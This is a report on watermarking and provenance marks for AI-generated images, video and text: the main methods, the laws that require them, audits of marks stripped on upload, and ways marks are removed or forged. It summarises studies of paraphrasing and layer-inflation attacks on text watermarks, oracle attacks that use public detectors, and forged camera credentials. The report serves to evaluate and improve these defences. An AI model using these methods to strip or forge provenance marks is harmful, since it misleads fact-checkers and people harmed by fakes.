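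The payload was slightly less reliable than the flag. SynthID-O recovered 99.59% of the bits correctly, but a code is useful only if every bit is right, since a wrong bit in a customer's code could point to the wrong customer. If errors struck each of the 136 bits independently, the whole code would be recovered correctly only about 57% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures. Companies can also repeat parts of the code so that software can correct errors, though this leaves fewer bits for the message. Gowal and colleagues didn't use repetition in these tests.

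### Why false positives matter more as checking spreads

The share of a watermark detector's alarms that are false depends on how many of the pictures it checks are marked, as well as on its false positive rate. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, 1,000 of them marked, using a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector would find nearly all the marked pictures and also flag about 1,000 unmarked ones, so about half of its alarms would be false. If 100,000 were marked, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be false. For the same reason, an alarm is much stronger evidence when someone already had a reason to suspect that particular picture than when a platform checks everything.

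The stated false positive rate may also be wrong. Tests for text watermarks assume that the keyed scores are random and independent, but people reuse common phrases, and the same phrase gets the same scores every time. With an unlucky key, ordinary human writing could score too high. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each setup, picked the one that behaved best on unmarked text, and then checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. For images, Gowal and colleagues avoid such assumptions by comparing each score with the scores of pictures known to be marked or unmarked. The detector can then return no verdict when the evidence is unclear. An accusation based on a watermark should rest on this kind of testing, not on the theoretical rate alone.

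### What a result proves

A positive result means that a model whose owner holds this key probably helped make the content. Anthropic says its key can answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" The result doesn't show how much Claude contributed. As Anthropic acknowledges, the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it has no bearing on who owns the text or is legally responsible for it.

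A positive result also doesn't show that the wording is unchanged. Developers design watermarks to survive light editing, so someone can alter an important detail, such as a number or a name, and leave the mark detectable. To detect such edits, Feng and colleagues propose putting two watermarks in the same text. The scores for the first depend only on the previous token, so an edit disturbs very few of them. The scores for the second depend on all the preceding text, so an edit disturbs the scores of every later token. If a detector finds the first mark but not the second, someone has probably changed the text. In their tests on two small open-weight models, this method caught far more tampering than any single watermark they compared it with.

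A negative result proves much less, and it doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may come from another company's model, which would use a different key and perhaps a different method. It may also come from Claude but be too short, too constrained in its wording or too heavily rewritten for the mark to be detected, or date from before Anthropic added the mark to that model. A student accused of using AI therefore can't clear their name with a negative result from Claude's detector. For a teacher, the result rules out only a long, lightly edited passage from a Claude model that adds the mark.

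## Who attaches the marks, and what made them do it?

Detectors can only find marks that someone has attached, so the first of the six conditions, marking at the source, depends on the companies that run AI generators, build cameras and sell editing software. Some began marking years before any law required it, and others waited until the second half of 2026.

### Images, video and audio

Google has published the largest count of marked outputs. Less than a year after launching SynthID for images, Google DeepMind (2024) extended it to text and to video, where it marks every frame. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio.

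The total had been 10 billion in May 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land, and 20 billion that November, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. That would mean a fivefold rise in the next six months, but the figures may not count the same things. The two earlier totals are for "pieces of content", and the ten billion that Gowal and colleagues reported included single video frames. If frames count, a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second adds 240 to the total.

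OpenAI now puts both kinds of mark on its pictures. It began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 generator in 2024, and later added them to the output of ImageGen and Sora. On May 19, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and its programming interface (API) would also carry SynthID, under a partnership with Google. It added SynthID to audio on July 31.

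Nvidia adopted SynthID in 2025, and Pichai named the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as new partners alongside OpenAI. Meta attaches C2PA metadata to AI-generated media, according to InfoQ (2026). All of these companies have a reputation to protect. The Next Web noted in *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026) that AI pictures come from a vast range of tools, and many of the tools' makers have little incentive to add marks.

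### Text

Companies mark text less uniformly. Google built SynthID into Gemini and released the code for its text watermark. Anthropic marks Claude's text in every country where it offers Claude.

OpenAI followed on October 5 with a watermark called textGrain, which it explained in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Rijo (2026) described the terms in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. In the European Union, OpenAI would turn the watermark on over the following weeks for "eligible" text from ChatGPT and Codex, on both free and paid plans. OpenAI did not define "eligible". Elsewhere the watermark would stay off, but developers in any country could turn it on for some models in the API. Only researchers and expert organizations that OpenAI approves can use the detector, which reports whether it finds the watermark and gives no information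 about the user.

A paragraph that ChatGPT writes for someone in Madrid may carry a watermark, while the same paragraph written for someone in Mexico City does not, and most readers can't check either one for a watermark.

### Cameras, phones and office software

Marking is rarer among devices that capture real pictures. Sony joined C2PA's steering committee in 2022, and in 2025 it released the PXW-Z300, a professional video camera that attaches Content Credentials as it records. Google's Pixel 10 phone, also from 2025, supports them. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded, presents the Pixel's release as the moment provenance reached millions of people in its annual letter, *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, on sale since early 2025, sign pictures that their owners edit with AI.

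C2PA has not announced a steering committee seat for Apple, but that is weak evidence about Apple's plans, since a company can use the standard without a seat. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the committee in 2024, and TikTok, previously an ordinary member, joined in July 2026. TikTok mainly distributes what other people make, so its seat has more to do with whether marks survive uploading than with who attaches them.

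Marks on office documents have to survive editing by several people. Microsoft (2026) explains that when Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft 365, creates a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file, the file can get a Content Credential. The credential may disappear once people start editing, because C2PA doesn't yet support Office co-authoring. Office therefore also writes its own marker into the file, and this marker remains through editing. It shows that AI contributed to the file, but not what it contributed.

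The text also carries the watermark of the company whose model wrote it, and checking for that watermark requires the same company's detector. Someone who receives a suspicious Word document may not know which company that is. Microsoft adds that none of this information records who wrote each part or who is responsible for publishing it.

### How many published pictures carry a credential

Despite announcements like these, few published pictures seem to carry marks, according to the best available count. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a crawler called Metawatch that collects images from websites and checks their metadata. According to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, the crawl of July 1, 2026 found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The share was 0.09% in May, but with numbers this small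 the rise could be chance.

Four of the 15 pictures were on the IPTC's own website. The other 11, roughly one image in 600, came from news sites, including the Astana Times in Kazakhstan, Le Pays in Chad and the Kathmandu Post. Newsrooms helped invent Content Credentials to protect real photographs, but the most common signer on these news sites was an AI company, OpenAI. It had signed six of the 15 pictures, the IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker or news agency had signed any.

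Two of the 15 also failed validation. One had an expired certificate, and the other's image had changed after signing, which typically happens when the network that delivers a site's pictures recompresses them.

Google's 100 billion marked items and Metawatch's 15 in 6,845 can both be right because they count different things. Google counts every picture or video its tools mark, including drafts that people delete and pictures they never post, and it doesn't say what share of all new images that represents. Metawatch counts published pictures, mostly on news sites, where the typical image is a photograph from a camera or an archive. It looks only for C2PA manifests, so it counts a picture with a SynthID watermark and no metadata as unmarked. It also checks each picture after the publisher's software has processed it, which may have removed the manifest.

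Neither figure measures how much AI-generated content carries a mark. Measuring that would require checking a sample of pictures known to be AI-generated for both metadata and watermarks where people see them. Still, the Metawatch figure is the better guide to whether a particular news photo will have a Content Credential, at least until many more cameras and publishers sign their photos.

C2PA announced in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. That number needs care, because the Content Authenticity Initiative gives the same figure for its own membership, and membership doesn't show use. By May 2026, only 31 companies had products that had passed C2PA's conformance programme.

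### The voluntary years

In the United States and Europe, companies began marking AI-generated content before any law required it. Google DeepMind launched SynthID five weeks after the White House pledges of 2023. Most of the large American AI companies joined C2PA's steering committee during 2024 and went on to mark pictures, sound and video before any legal deadline.

Aaronson described a working prototype of a text watermark at OpenAI in 2022. By August 2024 the company had had a finished version for nearly a year but had decided not to release it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. Almost 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI explained that it had put audio and visual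 marking first because people widely considered those media riskier.

Both explanations may be true. A fake video can probably do more harm than a fake paragraph. But marking pictures is also less likely to put off a company's customers than marking text, because few people mind if others learn that an illustration came from a generator, while a student or a copywriter may mind very much if others learn that about their writing.

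### Article 50(2) and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act made marking mandatory for companies that sell in Europe. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art.

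The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission, systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to comply, so the transition has only just ended. Microsoft updated its page on Microsoft 365 the day before the deadline. Content published before August needs no mark.

The law doesn't define what counts as an adequate mark, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is meant to do that. Independent experts drafted it over about nine months, with comments from industry, academics and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but companies must still comply with Article 50. Those that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to prove compliance some other way, and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns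 that they may face more requests for information.

What the code requires depends on the kind of content:

| Content | Required marks |
|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in a file that can hold metadata | Digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's answer | An imperceptible watermark |
| Very short text | No watermark |
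| Output that can't leave a closed device, such as a product that gives spoken instructions | One mark of either kind |

The two-mark rule exists because no single technique yet meets all four of the law's standards. Companies may keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce, but only in addition to the two marks.

Free-form text gets a single mark because it can't carry metadata. OpenAI's own tests show that watermarks are weak near the 200-token line, which is about 150 words. Rijo reported that the detector, when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, as one would expect where there is little choice of wording. The code allows for this weakness by letting companies limit text detectors to vetted users such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers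 and researchers. Detectors for other content that the public may see must be public and, with a narrow exception for heavy users of small services, free.

For accountability, it matters that the code requires the metadata to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The code encourages companies to add the time and the names of the system and provider. It does not ask for anything about the user, and it explicitly does not impose a general duty to keep people's prompts.

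The code also has a second part, for organizations that publish AI-generated material. They must show people a visible label, but this duty is much narrower than the duty to mark. For text, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains, it generally applies only to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The Act waives the label if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone holds ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. This exemption comes closer to accountability than any watermark does, because it requires a legally responsible publisher.

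### Who signed

By November 18, 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and 219 the part on labelling, so 56 had signed both. The signatories to the marking part include Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Not all of the 103 signatories run AI generators, however. They include Lufthansa, Barcelona's provincial council and several firms that sell marking or detection software, which the Commission also invited to sign. Well-known companies missing from the list include the image generator Midjourney, xAI, Amazon and Apple. Adobe is also missing, although it did more than almost anyone to create Content Credentials, as is ElevenLabs, although it has adopted SynthID. The list therefore shows who accepts this route to compliance,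 but it is a poor guide to who marks their output.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50(2), August 2, 2026, after the legislature had postponed it from January. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and a unique identifier. Text needs no disclosure. The Act will extend to large online platforms in January 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones, including Apple and Samsung, in January 2028, when their new devices must be able to mark what they record.

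China moved first with its Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 10, 2023, which require providers to attach technical marks to AI-generated content and visible labels to some kinds of it. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies later issued more detailed labelling measures, which have applied since September 1, 2025. These require a visible label on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They encourage watermarks but do not require them.

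Unlike the European code, California's and China's laws require a hidden label that names the provider, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. But only the EU requires a mark that stays with plain text when it is copied. California's law doesn't cover text, and China's visible label is lost when someone copies the paragraph without it.

### Did the law bring watermarks to text?

The evidence that the EU AI Act led companies to attach marks comes mostly from OpenAI. The company had a text watermark in 2023, held it back in 2024, and announced a text watermark in October 2026, two months after the Act's marking duty began, giving the Act as the reason. The defaults are stronger evidence than the timing, because OpenAI turned the watermark on by default in the EU and left it off by default elsewhere for the same products. If better technology or a change of mind had been the main cause,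 OpenAI would have had less reason to treat the EU differently.

A law could matter so much here because AI providers compete for users. In 2024, a ChatGPT user who disliked watermarks could have switched to a rival that didn't use them. A rule that binds every provider in Europe gives users less reason to switch, so each company loses fewer customers by marking its outputs. Outside Europe, where OpenAI has left the watermark off, marking could still drive its users to rivals.

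Google is the main counterexample. It marked Gemini's text in 2024, when no law in force required it to, after testing on millions of responses had shown no measurable loss of user satisfaction. That result is consistent with OpenAI's survey, because Google's test showed that people don't notice the watermark, while OpenAI had asked how they would feel about knowing it was there. Google also had some warning that a law was coming, since the European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before Google extended SynthID to text.

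Voluntary work also made the law workable. Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible, and Google's published method had shown that a company could watermark a popular chatbot at scale. Anthropic then built Claude's watermark on that method. For images, the code largely adopted what the leading companies were already doing, since OpenAI had combined signed metadata with a watermark three weeks before the final text came out. OpenAI had also helped draft the code, so the influence probably ran both ways. OpenAI endorsed the final code in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) and asked regulators to stay flexible about the limits of current techniques.

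The Content Authenticity Initiative credits regulation with speeding up awareness and adoption in 2025 but says its mission is older. That is fair for images and cameras. Text is the only medium where most of the large providers waited until a law applied before marking their output. The evidence that the law changed their behaviour is strong for OpenAI and good for Anthropic, which also cites the Act.

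Such a law can affect people outside its jurisdiction. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, including in countries with no such rule. The American blogger John Gruber objected strongly in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026), partly because a European regulation now affects the choice of words everywhere. That is a reasonable objection even for people who think the watermark is harmless.

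The law has so far led companies to watermark AI-generated text, but checking for the watermarks lags well behind because OpenAI won't open its detector to the public, citing missed watermarks and false positives. The European code requires companies to lift such restrictions once more reliable detectors are the state of the art, but it sets no date.

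## Do the marks survive copying, uploading and deliberate removal?

A suspicious picture has usually passed through several phones, apps and websites before anyone checks it. Any of them can remove a mark by accident, and some people remove marks on purpose. Content Credentials usually disappear in ordinary handling. A good image watermark survives ordinary handling but may not survive deliberate removal. Text watermarks are easier to remove than image watermarks, whether by accident or on purpose.

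### Why uploading removes the metadata

Social media platforms rarely publish the file that a user uploads. Their software turns the picture into pixels and writes new, smaller files from them, a process called re-encoding. The metadata sits beside the pixels in the original file, so the new files contain it only if the software copies it. A screenshot loses the metadata because it saves only what is on the screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" among the things that strip Content Credentials.

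Copying the old manifest into the new file wouldn't be enough, because the re-encoded picture would no longer match the hash in the manifest. To keep the history intact, a platform has to treat the upload as an ingredient, as an editing program does, and sign a new manifest. It then has to maintain a signing certificate and protect a key, so dropping the metadata is much easier.

### What happened to marked files on social media

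A platform can read a picture's metadata at upload, label the post as AI-made, and then publish a copy without the metadata. A platform can also read the metadata and show viewers no label. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's content authenticity work, told Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A full audit therefore has to check both whether the mark is still in the file and whether viewers see a label.

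In a 2025 test preserved by the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large platforms with a digital marker disclosing that it was synthetic. All eight stripped the marker. Only YouTube added a warning, inside a description that viewers had to open.

Indicator has run two larger audits, but they count only labels:

| Test | What the testers posted | Platforms | Marker still in the file | Label shown to viewers |
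|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2025 | One AI video | 8 | On none | On one |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | Not counted | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | Not counted | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |

Both Indicator audits tested Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In the earlier one, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Every platform except Instagram had improved by March. Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 AI images Indicator posted there.

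Stripping explains only part of these results. Indicator found that labelling depended on the tool that made the file, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it. InfoQ reports that Meta attaches C2PA metadata to AI-generated media, but Indicator found that files from meta.ai did not seem to carry Content Credentials. According to IPTC, they instead carry an older metadata field that can mark an image as AI-made. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, so IPTC concludes that those three platforms don't read the field. That gap would be much easier to fix than stripping.

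Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow and lack only the will. He is probably right about reading a tag at upload. Writing and signing a new manifest for every upload is more work, but companies of this size could surely manage it. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the 2025 findings and said that labelling would improve over time. California's AI Transparency Act extends to large platforms in January 2027, so audits next year will show whether platforms do more under a legal duty than they did under their own promises.

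Until then, a file with only metadata can be left with no mark. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, tested its files for marks before posting them to four platforms. Images from Gemini, ChatGPT and the video company Runway had both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. Files from Grok, Adobe's video generator and the editing app CapCut had C2PA metadata but no SynthID. If a platform strips the metadata from a Grok picture, Google's detector will find neither mark.

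### Getting a lost manifest back

A soft binding, such as a watermark that holds an identifier, is meant to solve this problem by leading a checker to a stored copy of the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that the watermark and the manifest work best together when the watermark reconnects the file to the fuller record instead of repeating the same claim. If the identifier and the signed history disagree, a reviewer has a reason to investigate.

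Recovery works only if every bit of the identifier survives, which is harder than keeping the watermark detectable. Gowal and colleagues at Google tested several published watermarks that can carry a 100-bit identifier, including Adobe's TrustMark and Microsoft's InvisMark. After everyday edits, the better version of TrustMark recovered 87% of the bits on average and InvisMark recovered 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

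The averages don't show how much recovery depended on the type of change. TrustMark recovered about 99% of the bits after compression or added noise, but only 69% after changes such as rotation and cropping. An identifier would therefore often survive a platform's compression but be lost when somebody crops the picture to fit a post. Gowal and colleagues tested all these watermarks without error correction, so a real service could do better.

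SynthID-O did much better but had the same weakness. With the harshest combinations of edits, the detector still found the watermark in 98% of pictures, but the share of correct bits fell to 89%, or about 14 wrong bits in a 136-bit code. A checker could be nearly certain that a picture came from a SynthID partner but unable to tell which one.

Recovering a manifest also requires someone to store it, keep it available for years and let validators run by others search for it. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that best practice for these stores still needed research, including whether companies should pool them or leave them spread out. In public use so far, watermarks have done a simpler job. The one in Full Fact's march picture pointed to Google's tools but not to a stored record of how the picture was made.

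### Everyday edits to a watermarked picture

SynthID-O's 99.98% detection rate came from everyday edits of random strength. Gowal and colleagues also set every edit to its most severe level, at the same false positive rate:

| Edit, at its most severe | Found by SynthID-O | Found by the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 100% | 99.8% |
| Added noise | 99.96% | 100% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 100% |
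| Changes of shape, such as rotation | 99.97% | 76% |
| Several edits combined | 98% | 56% |
| All edits, on average | 99.7% | 83% |

SynthID-O's best rival differs from row to row. StegaStamp, an older watermark, matches it on noise and compression, but people who rated the pictures found that StegaStamp left more visible flaws than any other method. A more visible mark is easier to make robust, so a robustness score means little without a quality score.

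Google produced these figures itself, using edits it chose and ordinary photographs rather than AI-generated pictures. Outsiders have had trouble checking them. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tried to measure how well several watermarks held up, but Google's image and audio detectors returned only a yes-or-no answer, not a score that would show how much each edit weakened the mark. The researchers could measure this only for text, because Google had published the code for its text watermark.

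There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. After the American senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026, people shared screenshots of a fake picture of him on several platforms. The watermark was still detectable, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Taking a screenshot would have removed a Content Credential. One success can't establish a survival rate, though, because nobody hears about the fakes whose watermarks didn't survive.

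### Editing and rewriting watermarked text

A text watermark survives copying and pasting, but editing the words weakens it. SynthID-Text scores each token using that token and the four before it, so replacing one token can change the scores of up to five.

If someone replaces a share *e* of the tokens, scattered evenly through the text, the chance that a token and its four predecessors are all unchanged is (1 − *e*)⁵. The scores that don't survive look like those of unmarked text, so the signal shrinks in proportion to the surviving share, and the length needed for the same confidence grows with the inverse square of that share. When one token in ten changes, 59% of the scores survive and the detector needs about three times as much text. When one in four changes, 24% survive and it needs about 18 times as much. Clustered changes do less damage, so rewriting one paragraph of a long essay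 weakens the signal less than changing the same number of tokens throughout.

OpenAI's watermark has a different design but also weakens quickly. According to Rijo, detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

Paraphrasing can hide a text watermark from its detector. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024), a study from ETH Zurich, used an ordinary paraphrasing model, with no knowledge of the key, to rewrite watermarked passages of about 1,000 tokens. An attempt counted as successful only if the new text was still a good paraphrase and the detector, set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand, missed it. More than 90% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2% and 26% against two older watermarks. In Google's own earlier tests on texts of 1,000 tokens, paraphrasing cut the detector's ability to tell marked from unmarked text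 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

In *Vaporizer* (2026), by contrast, paraphrasing defeated SynthID-Text in only 14% of texts, and translation did so less often. Translation also lowered a standard measure of similarity to the original meaning by about 6%. The two studies used different paraphrasing models and defined success differently, so the percentages aren't comparable. The lower figure suggests that someone who runs a text through whatever tool is at hand will often leave the mark in place. The higher figure better indicates what a motivated person can do, because they can try other tools.

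SynthID-Text is weak against paraphrasing, and Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of this weakness to the number of earlier tokens that its scores depend on. Using more of them makes the watermark harder to forge but easier to break by editing. Google chose a setting that resists forgery well, which is defensible for a mark that people might use to accuse someone.

*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) proves that detecting SynthID-Text's watermark from a plain average of its scores becomes unreliable as the number of tournament layers grows. In experiments, the researchers used this weakness to defeat the watermark completely, without access to its inner workings. The result fits the earlier finding that later layers carry less signal, since a plain average counts all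 layers equally. But the proof doesn't automatically apply to the weighted average or the trained detector that Jovanović and colleagues tested.

In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and mixing it with other text all made SynthID-Text significantly harder to detect. To make the mark sturdier, they combined it with a second watermark based on the meaning of a passage, which should change less than its wording. This raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed marks and false alarms, by an average of 11.1%. The gain is useful but small compared with a 90% removal rate.

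### Attacks on image watermarks

Removing an image watermark deliberately is harder, and the public evidence about SynthID is limited. In April 2026, a developer published code and claimed to have reverse-engineered the watermark. Google said the code didn't work as claimed. AI Productivity, a site that reviews AI tools, noted that neither side had produced a rigorous third-party test. Both claims therefore remain unproven, though independent researchers can test the published code.

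In their paper on Google's SynthID watermark, Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. They focus on attackers who can use the service but can't see inside it. An attacker with a copy of the detector would have a much easier task, which is one reason Google keeps it on its own servers.

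They also point out that Google can update a detector whenever it learns of a new attack, but it can't change the watermark in a picture that somebody has already published. A weakness found next year would therefore apply to everything Google has already marked. An updated detector could compensate for some weaknesses, but not for a pattern that is simple to erase.

On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID detector for images and videos to everyone, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). The detector helps anyone who receives a doubtful picture, but it also lets people who want to remove the mark check whether they have succeeded, which security researchers call an oracle attack. Young and colleagues advise against publishing a detector without further safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys. Google's engineers mention limiting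 how many checks a user can make.

The European code's rule in favor of public detectors is right, despite the risk that they help attackers. A watermark that only its owner can read is little use to voters or fact-checkers, and an attacker who is prepared to work without a detector gains less from having one. The rule does make watermarks somewhat easier for experts to defeat. Other companies' detectors may be less reliable than Google's. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and reported that it had fooled all but one of them.

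### Why no watermark can resist everyone

A better design could make removal harder, but there is a theoretical reason to think it can't make removal impossible. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues explain why in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), which Young and colleagues cite when they warn about text watermarks. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks can't exist if two assumptions about the attacker hold.

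The attacker must be able to tell whether a given answer to a prompt is about as good as the one they started with. This is a weaker requirement than being able to write such an answer.

The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that often preserve quality. A long enough chain of these changes must be able to lead from one good answer to almost any other good answer to the same prompt.

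The proof also relies on the detector rarely flagging content that doesn't carry the mark, which is true of any usable detector. The attacker, who needs neither the key nor the detector, makes one random change after another and rejects those that lower the quality. The longer this goes on, the less the result depends on the starting point, until it is effectively a random pick from all the good answers. The detector flags hardly any of those, so it almost certainly won't flag this one.

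Raschka's weather passage is a small example. Its wording can vary in seven places, which gives 128 possible versions, and the key determines which one is used. Once random swaps have reached all seven places, every version is equally likely, so the chance of still having the key's version is 1 in 128. The same holds for any other rule for picking the version, as long as the attacker doesn't know it.

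Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become more realistic as AI improves, because better models are better at judging and rewording text. That seems right, and it counts against the hope that progress in AI will eventually fix watermarking.

The proof leaves more room than the word "impossible" suggests, however:

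- It doesn't rule out watermarks that survive particular kinds of change. SynthID-O's results on compression and cropping are compatible with it.
- It doesn't promise that removal is cheap. The chain of changes may be long, and every step needs a judgement of quality. For a single essay this hardly matters, but for a million videos it might.
- Its attacker ends up with another good answer to the prompt, which may not be the same answer. Someone who needs a particular forged photograph, with every detail in place, has fewer changes to choose from.
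- Either assumption can fail. A person who can't tell a sound legal brief from a bad one can't safely reword it, although a capable AI model could increasingly do the judging for them.
- It concerns missing marks only. If the detector has a low false positive rate, finding a watermark is still strong evidence.

Content with only one right wording leaves the attacker no room for random changes, but it leaves no room for a watermark either.

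### Careless users and determined ones

Many people who spread fakes take no precautions. They generate a picture, post it, and let others take screenshots of it. Image watermarks are very useful against these people, but Content Credentials are of little use until platforms stop removing them. Text watermarks fall in between. A long answer pasted unchanged will probably keep its watermark, but ordinary editing can make the watermark undetectable, even when the editor has nothing to hide.

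A determined user faces a much lower barrier. Deleting metadata takes no skill, and paraphrasing software can remove a text watermark while leaving the text usable. Removing an image watermark takes more effort, though how much is less certain, and anyone who finds it too much work can switch to a generator that adds no mark. Robustness still matters against attackers who work in bulk, because a removal step that takes a few minutes per picture can ruin a scheme that needs thousands of pictures.

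Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who post fake pictures do nothing to hide where the pictures came from. A detector as good as SynthID's would catch nearly all of the 95, which would greatly help platforms and fact-checkers. But a victim of fraud or blackmail is more likely to be looking for one of the other five, who tried to avoid being found. Penalties based on watermarks would have the same bias. A school that relied on them would mostly catch students who pasted an answer without thinking, and miss those who knew enough to rewrite it.

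## Can a mark be forged, or state something false?

A false mark gives an investigator a wrong answer that software reports as verified, whereas a missing mark gives no answer. This has already happened with Content Credentials, in a well-documented case that began with a camera.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On August 27, 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in a software update, promoting the feature as protection against falsified and manipulated images. Registered photographers could load a signing certificate onto the camera. Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered in one of the shooting modes. It let a certified camera sign a picture that came from an uncertified one.

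Nikon suspended the service, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this only stopped new users from getting certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. In the following weeks, Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of it on a screen.

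Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that their pictures' credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Nikon had little choice, but honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures.

Revocation also works only if validators check for it. C2PA's software could run this check, but the available validators skipped it by default. When Horshack made them run it, they rejected his forgeries. He asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic.

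*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates the revocation to November 2025 and reports that, months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the AI picture's signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Both had passed C2PA's conformance programme, but neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The picture of a pug pilot was obviously fake, but a plausible picture with the same signature could have fooled anyone who checked it with Adobe's tool.

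Nikon had still not restored the feature in early 2026, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in the camera's October 2026 update, which include several bug fixes but nothing about Content Credentials.

Content Credentials from phones can be forged too. In August, the security researcher David Buchanan presented an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026).

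### The University of Maryland analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* traces part of the Nikon case to C2PA's own rules. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, led the research, and one member of the team works for the NSA, which had recommended Content Credentials the year before.

The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, ran sample files through several public validators, examined Google's Pixel 10 phone and reviewed the conformance programme. It also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA, in which software works through the ways an exchange between honest parties and an attacker could unfold. The software checks for cases where the honest parties end up with different records of what happened.

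By the team's count, C2PA makes only two security claims. The team added three goals that it considers essential for any provenance system:

| What a validator should do | Whose goal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the credentials | C2PA's | It may accept a revoked certificate |
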